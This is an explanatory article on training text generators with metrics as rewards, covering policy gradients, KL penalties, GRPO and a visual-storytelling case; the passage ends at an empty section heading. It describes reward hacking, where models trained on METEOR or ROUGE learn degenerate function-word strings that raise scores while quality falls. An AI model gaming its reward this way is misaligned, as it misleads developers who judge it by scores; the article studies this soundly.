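# How the choice of metric as a reward changes what a text generator learns

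## From a text metric to a training signal

A text generator is a model that takes an input, such as a question, a document or an image, and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers grade these models with metrics, functions that give a piece of generated text a number meant to represent its quality. Many metrics compare the text with a reference, which is a human-written or otherwise trusted text for the same input. BLEU, a machine translation metric, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with its reference. For computer code, the metric may be the share of unit tests that a program passes.

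A metric can also serve as a reward, the number a model is trained to increase. Engineers were tuning the parameters of statistical translation systems against BLEU in the early 2000s, and in 2015 two research groups applied the idea to neural text generators. The practice has since spread to summaries, captions, dialogue, code and mathematical reasoning. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that evaluation metrics and the "reward models" used to train chatbots do the same job, since both score the quality of generated text. Yet fewer than 10% of the citations he counted were between the two fields.

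### Why next-token training misses a whole-text score

Most text generators first learn by predicting the next token of a reference text. For a reference $w_1, \dots, w_T$, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

which falls as the model gives more probability to each reference word, given the reference words before it.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, identified two mismatches between this loss and how people use and evaluate the model. First, the model continues correct text during training, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes, so errors accumulate. They called this mismatch exposure bias. Second, the loss scores one word at a time, while metrics such as BLEU score the whole output.

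BLEU cannot simply replace the loss, because it has no useful gradient. A small change in the model's parameters shifts its word probabilities smoothly, but the words it writes either stay the same or change abruptly. The score of the written text is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

### Sampling, scoring and adjusting probabilities

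The way round this is to differentiate the average score instead of the score of one text. Reinforcement learning supplies the vocabulary: the generator is a policy $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over outputs with parameters $\theta$, and the goal is to raise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)]$. This average changes smoothly with $\theta$, because $\theta$ determines how often each output $y$ occurs. Its gradient is

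$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates it from samples. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so the algorithm doesn't require its derivative, and the reward can come from a word count, a neural network or a test suite.

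The baseline $b$ can be any number that does not depend on the sampled output. Subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average gradient, because the extra term averages to $b$ times the gradient of the sum of all output probabilities, which is zero since that sum is always 1. Suppose every output scores between 0.30 and 0.40. Without a baseline, training pushes up the probability of every output it samples, and the model learns only from the small differences between these pushes. With $b = 0.35$, outputs that score above 0.35 become more probable and those that score below it become less probable.

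In each training step, the model writes an output and the metric scores it. The update then raises the probability of every token in the output if the score is above the baseline, and lowers it if the score is below. Ranzato and colleagues observed that this is nearly ordinary next-word training, except that the model trains on its own words instead of the reference, and the difference between the score and the baseline determines the size and direction of each update.

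The method needs a reasonable starting point because a random policy, with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, will practically never write anything worth reinforcing. Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge in reasonable time. They succeeded by first training the model on references (a warm start), then applying reinforcement learning to the last few words of each sentence and extending it a few words at a time toward the beginning. This raised the summary metric ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22 on headline writing and BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German-English translation.

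### How four methods choose samples and a baseline

Minimum risk training minimises the expected loss over a set of candidates for each input, where the loss is the negative of the metric. In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) built each set by sampling up to 100 translations of the source sentence and adding the reference, then rescaled the candidates' probabilities to sum to one. In the gradient of the expected loss, the set's weighted average score acts as the baseline, so training raises a candidate's probability when it scores above that average.

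*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) introduced self-critical training for captions. The model samples one caption at random and writes another greedily, taking the most probable word at every step. The method then subtracts the greedy caption's score from the sampled caption's score.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the coming reward. It generates a batch of outputs with the current policy and makes several passes over that batch. By the second pass, the policy has changed from the one that generated the batch. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) therefore weighted each step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and used clipping to remove the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, for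 instance 0.8 to 1.2. They tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. The version with clipping averaged 0.82, while the version without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without the second network, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes as typically the same size as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, sampled 64 outputs per question, used the group's mean reward as the baseline and divided the difference by the group's standard deviation:

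$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The details of these algorithms can also affect the text. *OR Else* (2026) reviews GRPO's successors and lists a corrected objective for a bias in the original that can favour ever longer responses. Someone who sees a model grow wordy when trained on a metric should therefore rule out the algorithm as the cause before blaming the metric.

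### The KL penalty and its optimum

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on the few that tie for first place. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation had produced milder versions of this collapse, with less fluent and more repetitive outputs.

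The common remedy is a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the policy as it stood before reward training began. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and becomes large when $\pi$ favours outputs that $\pi_0$ hardly ever produces. Training then maximises

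$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximises this has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z$ the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, take the starting probability of each output, multiply it by the exponential of its score over $\beta$, and normalise.

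*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes out the proof line by line. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

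According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same formula gives the optimum whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness. Swapping one metric for another changes only $R$, so the formula predicts what a given starting model would become under each metric if training ran to completion.

Real training only approximates that endpoint. Many PPO recipes subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it to the loss. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set KL distance.

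### A small advantage in score, a large change in behaviour

Suppose that for some prompt the starting model has just two possible outputs. One is sensible, has probability 0.99 and scores 0.35 on the metric. The other is odd, has probability 0.01 and scores 0.40, because the metric happens to overlook what is wrong with it. Dividing the optimum for one output by the optimum for the other removes $Z$:

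$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{odd})}{\pi^*(\text{sensible})} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{0.40 - 0.35}{\beta}\right).$$

At $\beta = 0.05$, the exponential is $e^1 \approx 2.7$, and the odd output ends up with a probability of about 3%. At $\beta = 0.01$, it is $e^5 \approx 148$, which is enough to overcome the initial 99-to-1 odds against the odd output and make it the more likely one.

| | Probability of the odd output | Average score |
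|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0% | 0.3505 |
| β = 0.05 | 2.7% | 0.3513 |
| β = 0.01 | 60.0% | 0.3800 |
| β = 0.005 | 99.6% | 0.3998 |

Every row uses the same metric, with the same error, but the rows differ in optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection favours outputs with a high metric score. Lowering $\beta$ is one way to increase this pressure. Because $\beta$ is in the units of the score, reporting the metric on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, without changing $\beta$, multiplies the pressure by a hundred.

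The average score rises by 0.03 between the first row and the third, which looks like progress on a training chart, but the share of sensible outputs falls from 99% to 40%. This is reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. It involves no intention on the model's part. It also differs from the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe, which can happen without any error in the reward. The scores would be the same if the odd output were the better text, so a rising reward alone is not enough to determine whether the text is getting better or worse.

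Under GRPO, a metric with a tiny but consistent preference for some quirk can give a strong training signal, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap in scores. In a group of 64 outputs where one is odd and 63 are sensible, the odd one gets an advantage of about 7.9 and each of the others about −0.13, whether the odd output scores 0.351 or 0.90. At the starting probabilities, 47% of groups of 64 contain at least one odd output.

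### Selection, filtering and preference pairs

A metric can shape output without any policy gradient. In best-of-n selection, the model writes $n$ outputs, the metric scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model's parameters don't change. In the example above, the odd output is selected whenever it appears among the samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. That is 1% for a single sample, 47% for 64 samples and 63% for 100. A larger $n$ favors high-scoring outputs more strongly, as a smaller $\beta$ does in training.

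Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a technique from translation, also starts from a pool of samples, but it needs no reference written by a person. It treats the other samples as stand-in references and picks the candidate that agrees best with them on average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y' \in C} M(y, y'),$$

where $C$ is the pool and $M$ a metric that compares two texts. A freak output that resembles nothing else in the pool tends to lose. The metric still decides what counts as resemblance, so its blind spots still influence the choice.

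In data filtering, developers apply the metric before training. They sample outputs, keep those that pass a threshold and run ordinary next-token training on them. In the example, a threshold of 0.38 would keep only odd outputs, and the new model would learn from them without receiving a score. Developers can also turn scores into preference pairs by labelling the higher-scoring of two outputs as the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to favour that output over the other.

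*DeepSeekMath* puts filtering, preference pairs, PPO and GRPO into one formula. Each method multiplies the gradient of an output's log-probability by a coefficient, and the methods differ in where the outputs come from and how the score becomes the coefficient. Filtering gives every accepted output the same weight and ignores the rejected ones. GRPO raises an output's probability more the further its score is above the average for its group, and lowers the probability of outputs that score below that average. In the paper's experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, filtering samples from the current policy worked better than filtering samples from the starting model, though the gap appeared late in training, and GRPO did better than both. Samples from the current policy reflect what the model has already learned from the reward, which makes training more effective but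 also makes a flawed reward easier to exploit.

### The families of metric

Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, released RL4LMs, a software library that lets researchers plug a wide range of metrics into the same training algorithms. It sorts them into five groups:

- Word-overlap metrics, such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, count words or word sequences shared with a reference.
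- Model-based semantic metrics, such as BERTScore and BLEURT, use a neural network to compare an output with its reference in meaning; the usual name for them is learned metrics.
- Task-specific metrics suit one kind of work, as CIDEr does for image captions and PARENT for descriptions of data tables.
- Diversity, fluency and naturalness metrics include counts of distinct phrases and perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a language model gives a text, so that a low value means predictable text.
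- Preference metrics come from networks trained on human choices between outputs.

Unit tests for code belong to the task-specific group. A more recent kind of reward is given for reasoning that makes a known reference answer more probable. It is closest to perplexity, since both are computed from a language model's probabilities.

Early results showed that the choice of metric matters. In the main experiments of Ranzato and colleagues, a model trained on BLEU reached a BLEU score of 9.32, while one trained on ROUGE reached 5.80, below the 8.16 from ordinary next-word training. Rennie and colleagues trained one captioning model on several metrics in turn. Training on METEOR raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5, while training on CIDEr improved all four metrics they measured. These comparisons relied on automatic metrics, with no human judge, so they show that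 different rewards lead to different text, but not which reward leads to the best text. Answering that requires knowing what habits a model learns from each family of metrics, and which families still track quality under heavy optimisation.

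## Rewards from word overlap: BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, the three best-known word-overlap metrics, appeared between 2002 and 2005 as cheap ways to grade finished systems. BLEU and METEOR were made for machine translation, and ROUGE for summaries. Their designers tested them against human ratings of texts from systems that had not trained on the score, so the tests don't show how the metrics behave once a model adapts to them.

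### BLEU

BLEU starts from precision, the share of an output's n-grams (sequences of $n$ words) that also occur in a reference. But a bad output can have high precision. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), give the example of a "translation" that repeats the word "the" seven times. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", all seven words occur in it, so precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count of each n-gram at the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

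With $p_n$ as the clipped precision for n-grams of length $n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \min\!\big(1,\, e^{\,1 - r/c}\big),$$

where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference closest to it in length. The factor BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a very short output could have near-perfect precision. Papineni and colleagues use the two-word output "of the", whose words and word pair all occur in the references. The closest reference has 16 words, so the brevity penalty multiplies the score by $e^{-7}$, or about 0.0009.

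If any one of the four precisions is zero, their geometric mean, and so the whole score, is zero. Papineni and colleagues considered this harmless because they added up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, and a test set of reasonable size almost always contains some four-word matches. They also warned that scores for individual sentences often differ from human judgments. A system that writes "East Asian economy" scores poorly if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but they expected such differences to cancel out when comparing systems over many sentences. Reward training lacks that protection because it scores outputs one at a time and adjusts the model after each batch.

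### ROUGE

ROUGE measures mainly recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. For a single reference, Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), defines

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{number of matching n-grams}}{\text{number of n-grams in the reference}}.$$

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with any number of other words in between. For a reference of $m$ words and an output of $n$ words,

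$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}.$$

The constant $\beta$ here sets the weight of recall against precision and is unrelated to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 1$ the formula becomes $2\,\mathrm{LCS}/(m+n)$. The Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarisation contests, set $\beta$ so high that only recall counted. This was tolerable when every system had to write summaries of about the same length, but recall alone, used as a reward with no length limit, would favour ever longer text.

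Lin illustrates ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. ROUGE-L ranks the two correctly, whereas ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. But ROUGE-L still gives 0.5 to a sentence that swaps the killer and the victim.

### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, set out to repair BLEU's weaknesses, among them the missing recall and the zeros on single sentences. METEOR first aligns the two texts word by word. Each word pairs with at most one word on the other side, first by exact form, then by word stem, then by synonym. Where several alignments match equally many words, METEOR picks the one with the fewest crossing lines. With $P$ and $R$ as the precision and recall of single words, it computes

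$$F_{\text{mean}} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}, \qquad \text{Penalty} = 0.5 \left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{3}, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F_{\text{mean}}\,(1 - \text{Penalty}).$$

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. "The president spoke to the audience" matches the reference "the president then spoke to the audience" in two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience". With six matches, the penalty is $0.5 \times (2/6)^3$, or about 2%, and the score is 0.85. If every matched word is its own chunk, the penalty reaches its maximum of one half. With several references, METEOR keeps the best score.

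Good evidence supported METEOR's heavy weight on recall. Banerjee and Lavie compared each metric's scores for whole systems with human ratings on Chinese-English translations. The correlation was 0.817 for BLEU, 0.941 for single-word recall alone, and 0.964 for full METEOR. By this measure, the usual standard for an evaluation metric, METEOR was clearly better than BLEU.

### Two outputs against one reference

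A made-up example shows how differently the formulas work on text that no ordinary system would produce. The reference is "the family went to the beach and they had a great time in the sun" (15 words), and the two outputs have eight words each. The first, "everyone enjoyed a sunny day by the sea", is a fair paraphrase. The second, "the to the and they a in the", contains only function words, the small grammatical words that occur in almost any text. The table counts exact matches only.

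| | Paraphrase | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Matching word pairs | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Matching three-word sequences | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L (β = 1) | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| METEOR (2005) | 0.07 | 0.49 |

BLEU gives the function words a score of zero because they contain no three-word sequence from the reference, and the geometric mean makes the whole score zero if any part is zero. Clipping doesn't lower their score, since the reference also contains "the" three times. But BLEU gives the paraphrase zero as well, so the reward wouldn't train a model that produced both to favor either one.

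ROUGE-L rewards the string because the common subsequence can skip any number of words. All eight function words occur in the reference in the same order, and the formula gives "the" and "beach" equal weight.

Under METEOR, the string has perfect precision and a recall of 8/15, which gives an $F_{\text{mean}}$ of 0.56. The fragmentation penalty reduces this by only 12%. The eight matches form five chunks, because "to the", "and they" and "in the" are also word pairs in the reference, and the penalty is half the cube of 5/8. Even a scramble with no adjacent matches would lose only half and score 0.28, four times as much as the paraphrase.

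The formula for $F_{\text{mean}}$ also shows which words pay. If the output has $c$ words, the reference $r$ words and $m$ of them match, then $P = m/c$ and $R = m/r$, and the expression reduces to

$$F_{\text{mean}} = \frac{10\,m}{c + 9r}.$$

Each additional word adds 1 to the denominator, and 10 to the numerator if it matches. If we ignore the penalty, adding a word raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is above $F_{\text{mean}}/10$. At an $F_{\text{mean}}$ of 0.5, any chance above 5% is enough. For ROUGE-L with $\beta = 1$, the threshold is half the current score, or 15% at a score of 0.3. Under either metric, the safest additions are function words, because they are the most likely to appear in an unseen reference, while a specific noun such as "beach" is riskier.

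### One storytelling model trained on four metrics

In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) effectively tested this reasoning on visual storytelling, in which a model writes a short story about five photos from an album, usually one sentence per photo. The VIST dataset provided 40,098 stories for training and 5,050 for testing, with five human-written stories for each album. These references differ widely because writers invent feelings, relationships and events that the photos don't show. For a photo of two children on a porch, one writer describes siblings excited about the first day of school, while another describes a quarrel.

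The model encoded the photos with an image network and a recurrent network, then wrote the five sentences with five decoders that shared their weights. Wang and colleagues explain on their code page that they first trained the model with cross-entropy. The resulting model, XE-ss, also used scheduled sampling, which sometimes feeds the model its own previous word instead of the reference word. They then trained it further with policy gradients, using BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L or CIDEr as the reward. CIDEr, a caption metric, measures agreement with the references and gives rare phrases more weight than common ones. The paper describes no KL penalty for these runs.

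The table gives the scores on the test stories. The last two rows are models with learned rewards.

| Training | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only (XE-ss) | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 62.3 | 38.2 | 22.5 | 13.7 |
| METEOR reward | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 | 68.1 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 6.8 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 | 58.1 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
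| BLEU reward | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 | 62.1 | 38.0 | 22.6 | 13.9 |
| CIDEr reward | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 | 61.9 | 37.8 | 22.5 | 13.8 |
| GAN | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.0 | 62.8 | 38.8 | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| AREL | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.4 | 63.8 | 39.1 | 23.2 | 14.1 |

Training on METEOR raised METEOR from 34.8 to 40.2, a far larger gain than any other method achieved on that metric, but BLEU-4 fell by half and CIDEr fell almost to zero. Training on ROUGE raised ROUGE-L by about four points but reduced BLEU-4 and CIDEr to zero. The BLEU and CIDEr rewards hardly changed any of the scores, and training on CIDEr slightly lowered CIDEr itself.

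### METEOR and ROUGE: a reward too easy to game

A story from the METEOR-trained model begins "We had a great time to have a lot of the." and ends "The, and it were to be the." Wang and colleagues report an average METEOR score of 40.2 for it, the same as the model's overall score. This may mean the model wrote much the same text for every album.

Each part of this text helps its METEOR score. The opening is a stock phrase with a good chance of matching somewhere, and "I had a great time" occurs in a human-written story about a hike that Wang and colleagues show in their slides. The pronouns, articles and forms of "to be" that follow occur in nearly any story. Nouns are almost absent, though a reader needs them to learn what happened. Short runs such as "a lot of" and "to be" keep the fragmentation penalty low. If matched words come in pairs on average, the penalty is $0.5 \times (1/2)^3$,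 or 6%, and if they come in threes it is below 2%.

The scores fit this explanation. Under METEOR training, BLEU-1, which measures single-word matches, rose from 62.3 to 68.1. BLEU-2 fell by about three points, and BLEU-4, which requires four-word matches, fell from 13.7 to 6.8. The model had learned to match more words, but in shorter sequences. CIDEr fell sharply because it gives little weight to common phrases, and the output contained little else.

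ROUGE-L has no penalty for gaps, and training on it produced even more broken text, with "we the was a . and to the ." repeated five times. BLEU-2 fell by half, and almost no three-word sequences matched the reference. METEOR also fell, from 34.8 to 27.0, so the damage showed even in a metric with a weak penalty for word order. METEOR training, however, raised ROUGE-L slightly, so someone who checked the METEOR-trained model with ROUGE-L alone would have seen an improvement.

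How well this result carries over to current software depends on the version of METEOR. Wang and colleagues cite the 2005 paper and scored their stories with existing evaluation code for the VIST dataset, but they don't name a version. *Meteor 1.5*, by Denkowski, documents a later release with different default settings for English. These settings give a matched content word three times the weight of a function word, raise the maximum penalty from 0.5 to 0.6, and replace the cube with a power of 0.2, so the penalty stays close to its maximum unless the matching runs are very long. When words match in pairs, the penalty lowers the score by 52% instead of 6%.

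To score 0.402 with matches in pairs, a text must have an $F_{\text{mean}}$ of 0.43 under the 2005 formula and 0.84 under the later defaults. A story with almost no nouns could hardly reach 0.84 when content words count triple. The reported scores therefore probably came from the 2005 formula or from milder settings, which the later software also offers, rather than from its defaults.

With the newer defaults, the function words in the beach example would still score higher than the paraphrase. Their score falls from 0.49 to about 0.14, while the paraphrase's falls from 0.07 to about 0.03. These figures again count only exact matches. The newer version can also match paraphrases from a table, which might raise the paraphrase's score.

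### BLEU and CIDEr: a reward too sparse to teach

The BLEU-trained model did not find a way to game the metric, but it did not learn to tell better stories either. Wang and colleagues plotted the BLEU-3 and CIDEr scores of individual test stories and found a large number close to zero on both, although many of these stories made sense. One, about a meal in a restaurant, includes the sentences "The food was delicious" and "I had a great time". Its reference describes a table of healthy and beautiful food. The two stories share the word pairs "food was" and "of food" but no sequence of three words, so BLEU-3 is zero.

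If all the stories the model samples for an album score zero, none beats the baseline, so training doesn't push the model towards the better ones. The few stories that score above zero may do so because of an accidental match such as "at the end of the day".

This problem is much worse in free storytelling than in other tasks, because five stories about one album may share little beyond their function words. Translators of the same sentence often choose the same phrases, and training on BLEU did raise BLEU in the translation experiments of Ranzato and colleagues. Five captions of one photo also resemble each other, which helps explain why training on CIDEr improved every metric that Rennie and colleagues measured on captions.

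Sparse rewards and easily gamed rewards need opposite fixes. Giving partial credit for short matches would fix BLEU's zeros, but the models trained on METEOR and ROUGE exploited short matches. Banerjee and Lavie tried a version of BLEU that used an ordinary average of the n-gram scores instead of the geometric mean, and found that it agreed better with human judgments. In the beach example, that average (before the brevity penalty) would give the paraphrase 0.06 and the function words 0.36, so the model would now receive a signal, but one that favours the function words over the paraphrase.

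METEOR's higher agreement with human raters did not help here either. The raters had scored translations from ordinary systems, where a text with the right function words usually has the right nouns too, so recall was a good sign of quality. Recall was no longer a reliable sign of quality in the texts produced by training on METEOR.

### How people judged the stories

Wang and colleagues also ran a kind of Turing test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A worker saw a human-written story and a machine-written one, and had to decide which was which. Five workers judged each of the 150 stories.

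| Training | Worker picked the machine's story as human | Unsure | Worker picked the human's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only (XE-ss) | 22.4% | 5.9% | 71.7% |
| BLEU reward | 23.4% | 8.7% | 67.9% |
| CIDEr reward | 13.8% | 5.9% | 80.3% |
| GAN | 34.3% | 5.2% | 60.5% |
| AREL | 38.4% | 7.4% | 54.2% |

The table omits the METEOR- and ROUGE-trained models because Wang and colleagues did not have people evaluate them. The evidence against those two rewards comes from the other metrics and the printed examples. The examples will convince most readers that the stories got worse, but without human ratings we don't know how much worse, or how early in training the decline began.

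With 750 judgments per model, the one-point difference between the BLEU-trained model and the warm start could easily be due to chance. The CIDEr-trained model fooled workers much less often than the warm start did, although no automatic score had moved by more than 0.6 points. This could mean that the stories got worse in a way all four metrics missed. But in a second survey, workers compared stories from AREL directly with stories from each of the other models, and the CIDEr-trained model did better than the warm start. On relevance to the photos, 28.2% preferred its story to AREL's, compared with 25.1% for the warm start, and it was also somewhat ahead on expressiveness and concreteness. Together, the surveys don't establish that CIDEr training made the stories worse.

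Hsu, Chu and colleagues, in *Learning to Rank Visual Stories From Human Ranking Data*, later collected human rankings of visual stories and found that the usual automatic metrics correlated little with human evaluation. So on this task, word overlap was a poor measure of quality even before models were trained to maximize it.

### A reward learned from human stories

AREL, short for adversarial reward learning, was the alternative that Wang and colleagues proposed. It replaces the fixed formula with a second neural network, which reads a sentence together with its photo and outputs a reward. The two networks train in alternation. The reward network changes its parameters so as to widen the gap

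$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human stories}}[R(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model's stories}}[R(y)],$$

and the storytelling model then trains to raise its own reward, with a bonus for keeping its outputs varied. The best policy for a given reward network has probabilities proportional to $\exp(R(y))$. This is the same optimum as under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ if every story were equally likely under the starting model.

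Because the model and the reward network train in alternation, the method can correct tricks that a fixed metric would reward throughout training. If the model settles on a string of articles, for example, that string appears among the machine-written examples in the next round, and the reward network learns to score it lower. The network also scores each sentence separately and needs no matching words from a reference, so a sensible story with unusual wording can still earn a reward. Wang and colleagues had to keep the rewards within fixed bounds because unbounded ones made training unstable.

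AREL improved the automatic metrics only slightly, raising METEOR from 34.8 to 35.0 and BLEU-4 from 13.7 to 14.1, but people saw a much larger difference. Workers mistook AREL's story for the human one 38.4% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the warm start. When they compared the two models' stories directly, 61.7% found AREL's more relevant to the photos and 25.1% preferred the warm start's. The paper's statement that the model fooled nearly half of the workers includes unsure answers as successes.

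Much of this gain probably comes from using a learned reward rather than from AREL's specific objective. The GAN in the table, a standard generative adversarial network in which one network is trained to distinguish human from machine text and the other to produce text that the first classifies as human, reached 34.3%. At the end of training, AREL's reward network still scored human stories higher on average than the model's stories, so the model could still have increased its reward.

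The storytelling models also exaggerated patterns in their training data. Male characters outnumbered female ones by about two to one in the training stories and by 3.4 to one in the generated stories. Parties were 6.5 times as common as graduations in the training stories and 10.7 times as common in the generated ones. None of the metrics in the experiment would detect either exaggeration.

### Earlier results in summarisation and translation

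Two earlier projects had compared metric-trained models with human ratings, on tasks where references constrain the wording more tightly. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, refined a translation model with a reward called GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. GLEU pools all n-grams up to length four, which avoids most of the zero scores BLEU gives single sentences, and takes the lower of precision and recall. On English-French, the refinement raised the BLEU score of their combined models from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, on a scale from 0 to 6, gave an average of 4.46 before and 4.44 after, so translation quality stayed about the same despite the higher BLEU score.

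Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a news summariser on ROUGE-L and obtained a more worrying result:

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability (1 to 10) | Relevance (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word training | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE-L wrote the least readable summaries, often with short, truncated sentences towards the end. Adding the ordinary next-word loss to the reward erased more than half of the gain in ROUGE-L but raised the ratings above those of the original model. The next-word loss trains the model on human-written sentences, which discourages strings that a person would never write, even when they score well. Its role is similar to that of a KL penalty.

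Later work questioned whether the reward itself causes the improvement in scores. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued that some gains may come from training that concentrates probability on outputs the model already favoured, whatever the reward. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tested a wider range of settings and reported evidence against that view. Their results depended on how widely the model explored and how they scaled the reward. Researchers have since returned to BLEU as a reward for chat models, which write fluently before reward training begins.

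## How the starting model and the KL penalty change the result

Training on METEOR ruined the storytelling model of Wang and colleagues, but the same metric has improved a different model on a different task, so the metric alone can't explain the outcome. A policy gradient changes probabilities through the outputs the model samples, so the starting model determines what the reward can act on. The KL penalty controls how far training can move the model from that starting point.

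### Which outputs the reward can reach

Suppose the best possible output for a prompt has a probability of one in a million under the starting model. It has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. Until it appears, its high score has no direct effect on training, though training on similar outputs can still raise its probability.

Choshen and colleagues simulated this problem for single tokens. They took 1,000 sets of next-token probabilities from a trained translation system with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. In each set, they declared one token correct and ran REINFORCE with a reward of 2 for that token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most probable at the start, and 0 for all others. The correct token became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after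 a million steps, which they estimated to be the length of a real training run.

The mediocre tokens caused the delay. The model sampled them far more often than the correct one, and because no reward was negative, each sample made them even more probable.

In a real German-English translation system, training on BLEU raised the BLEU score only from 30.31 to 30.73. When the starting system did not rank the reference's next word first, it ranked that word fourth or lower about half the time. Judging by the simulation, the reward could do little to correct those errors.

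The simulation is somewhat too pessimistic because it assumes one correct token at each position, whereas a translator can often choose among several good words. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that subtracting a baseline helps lower-ranked tokens rise, because training can then reduce the probability of samples that score below the baseline.

### The same rewards with and without a warm start

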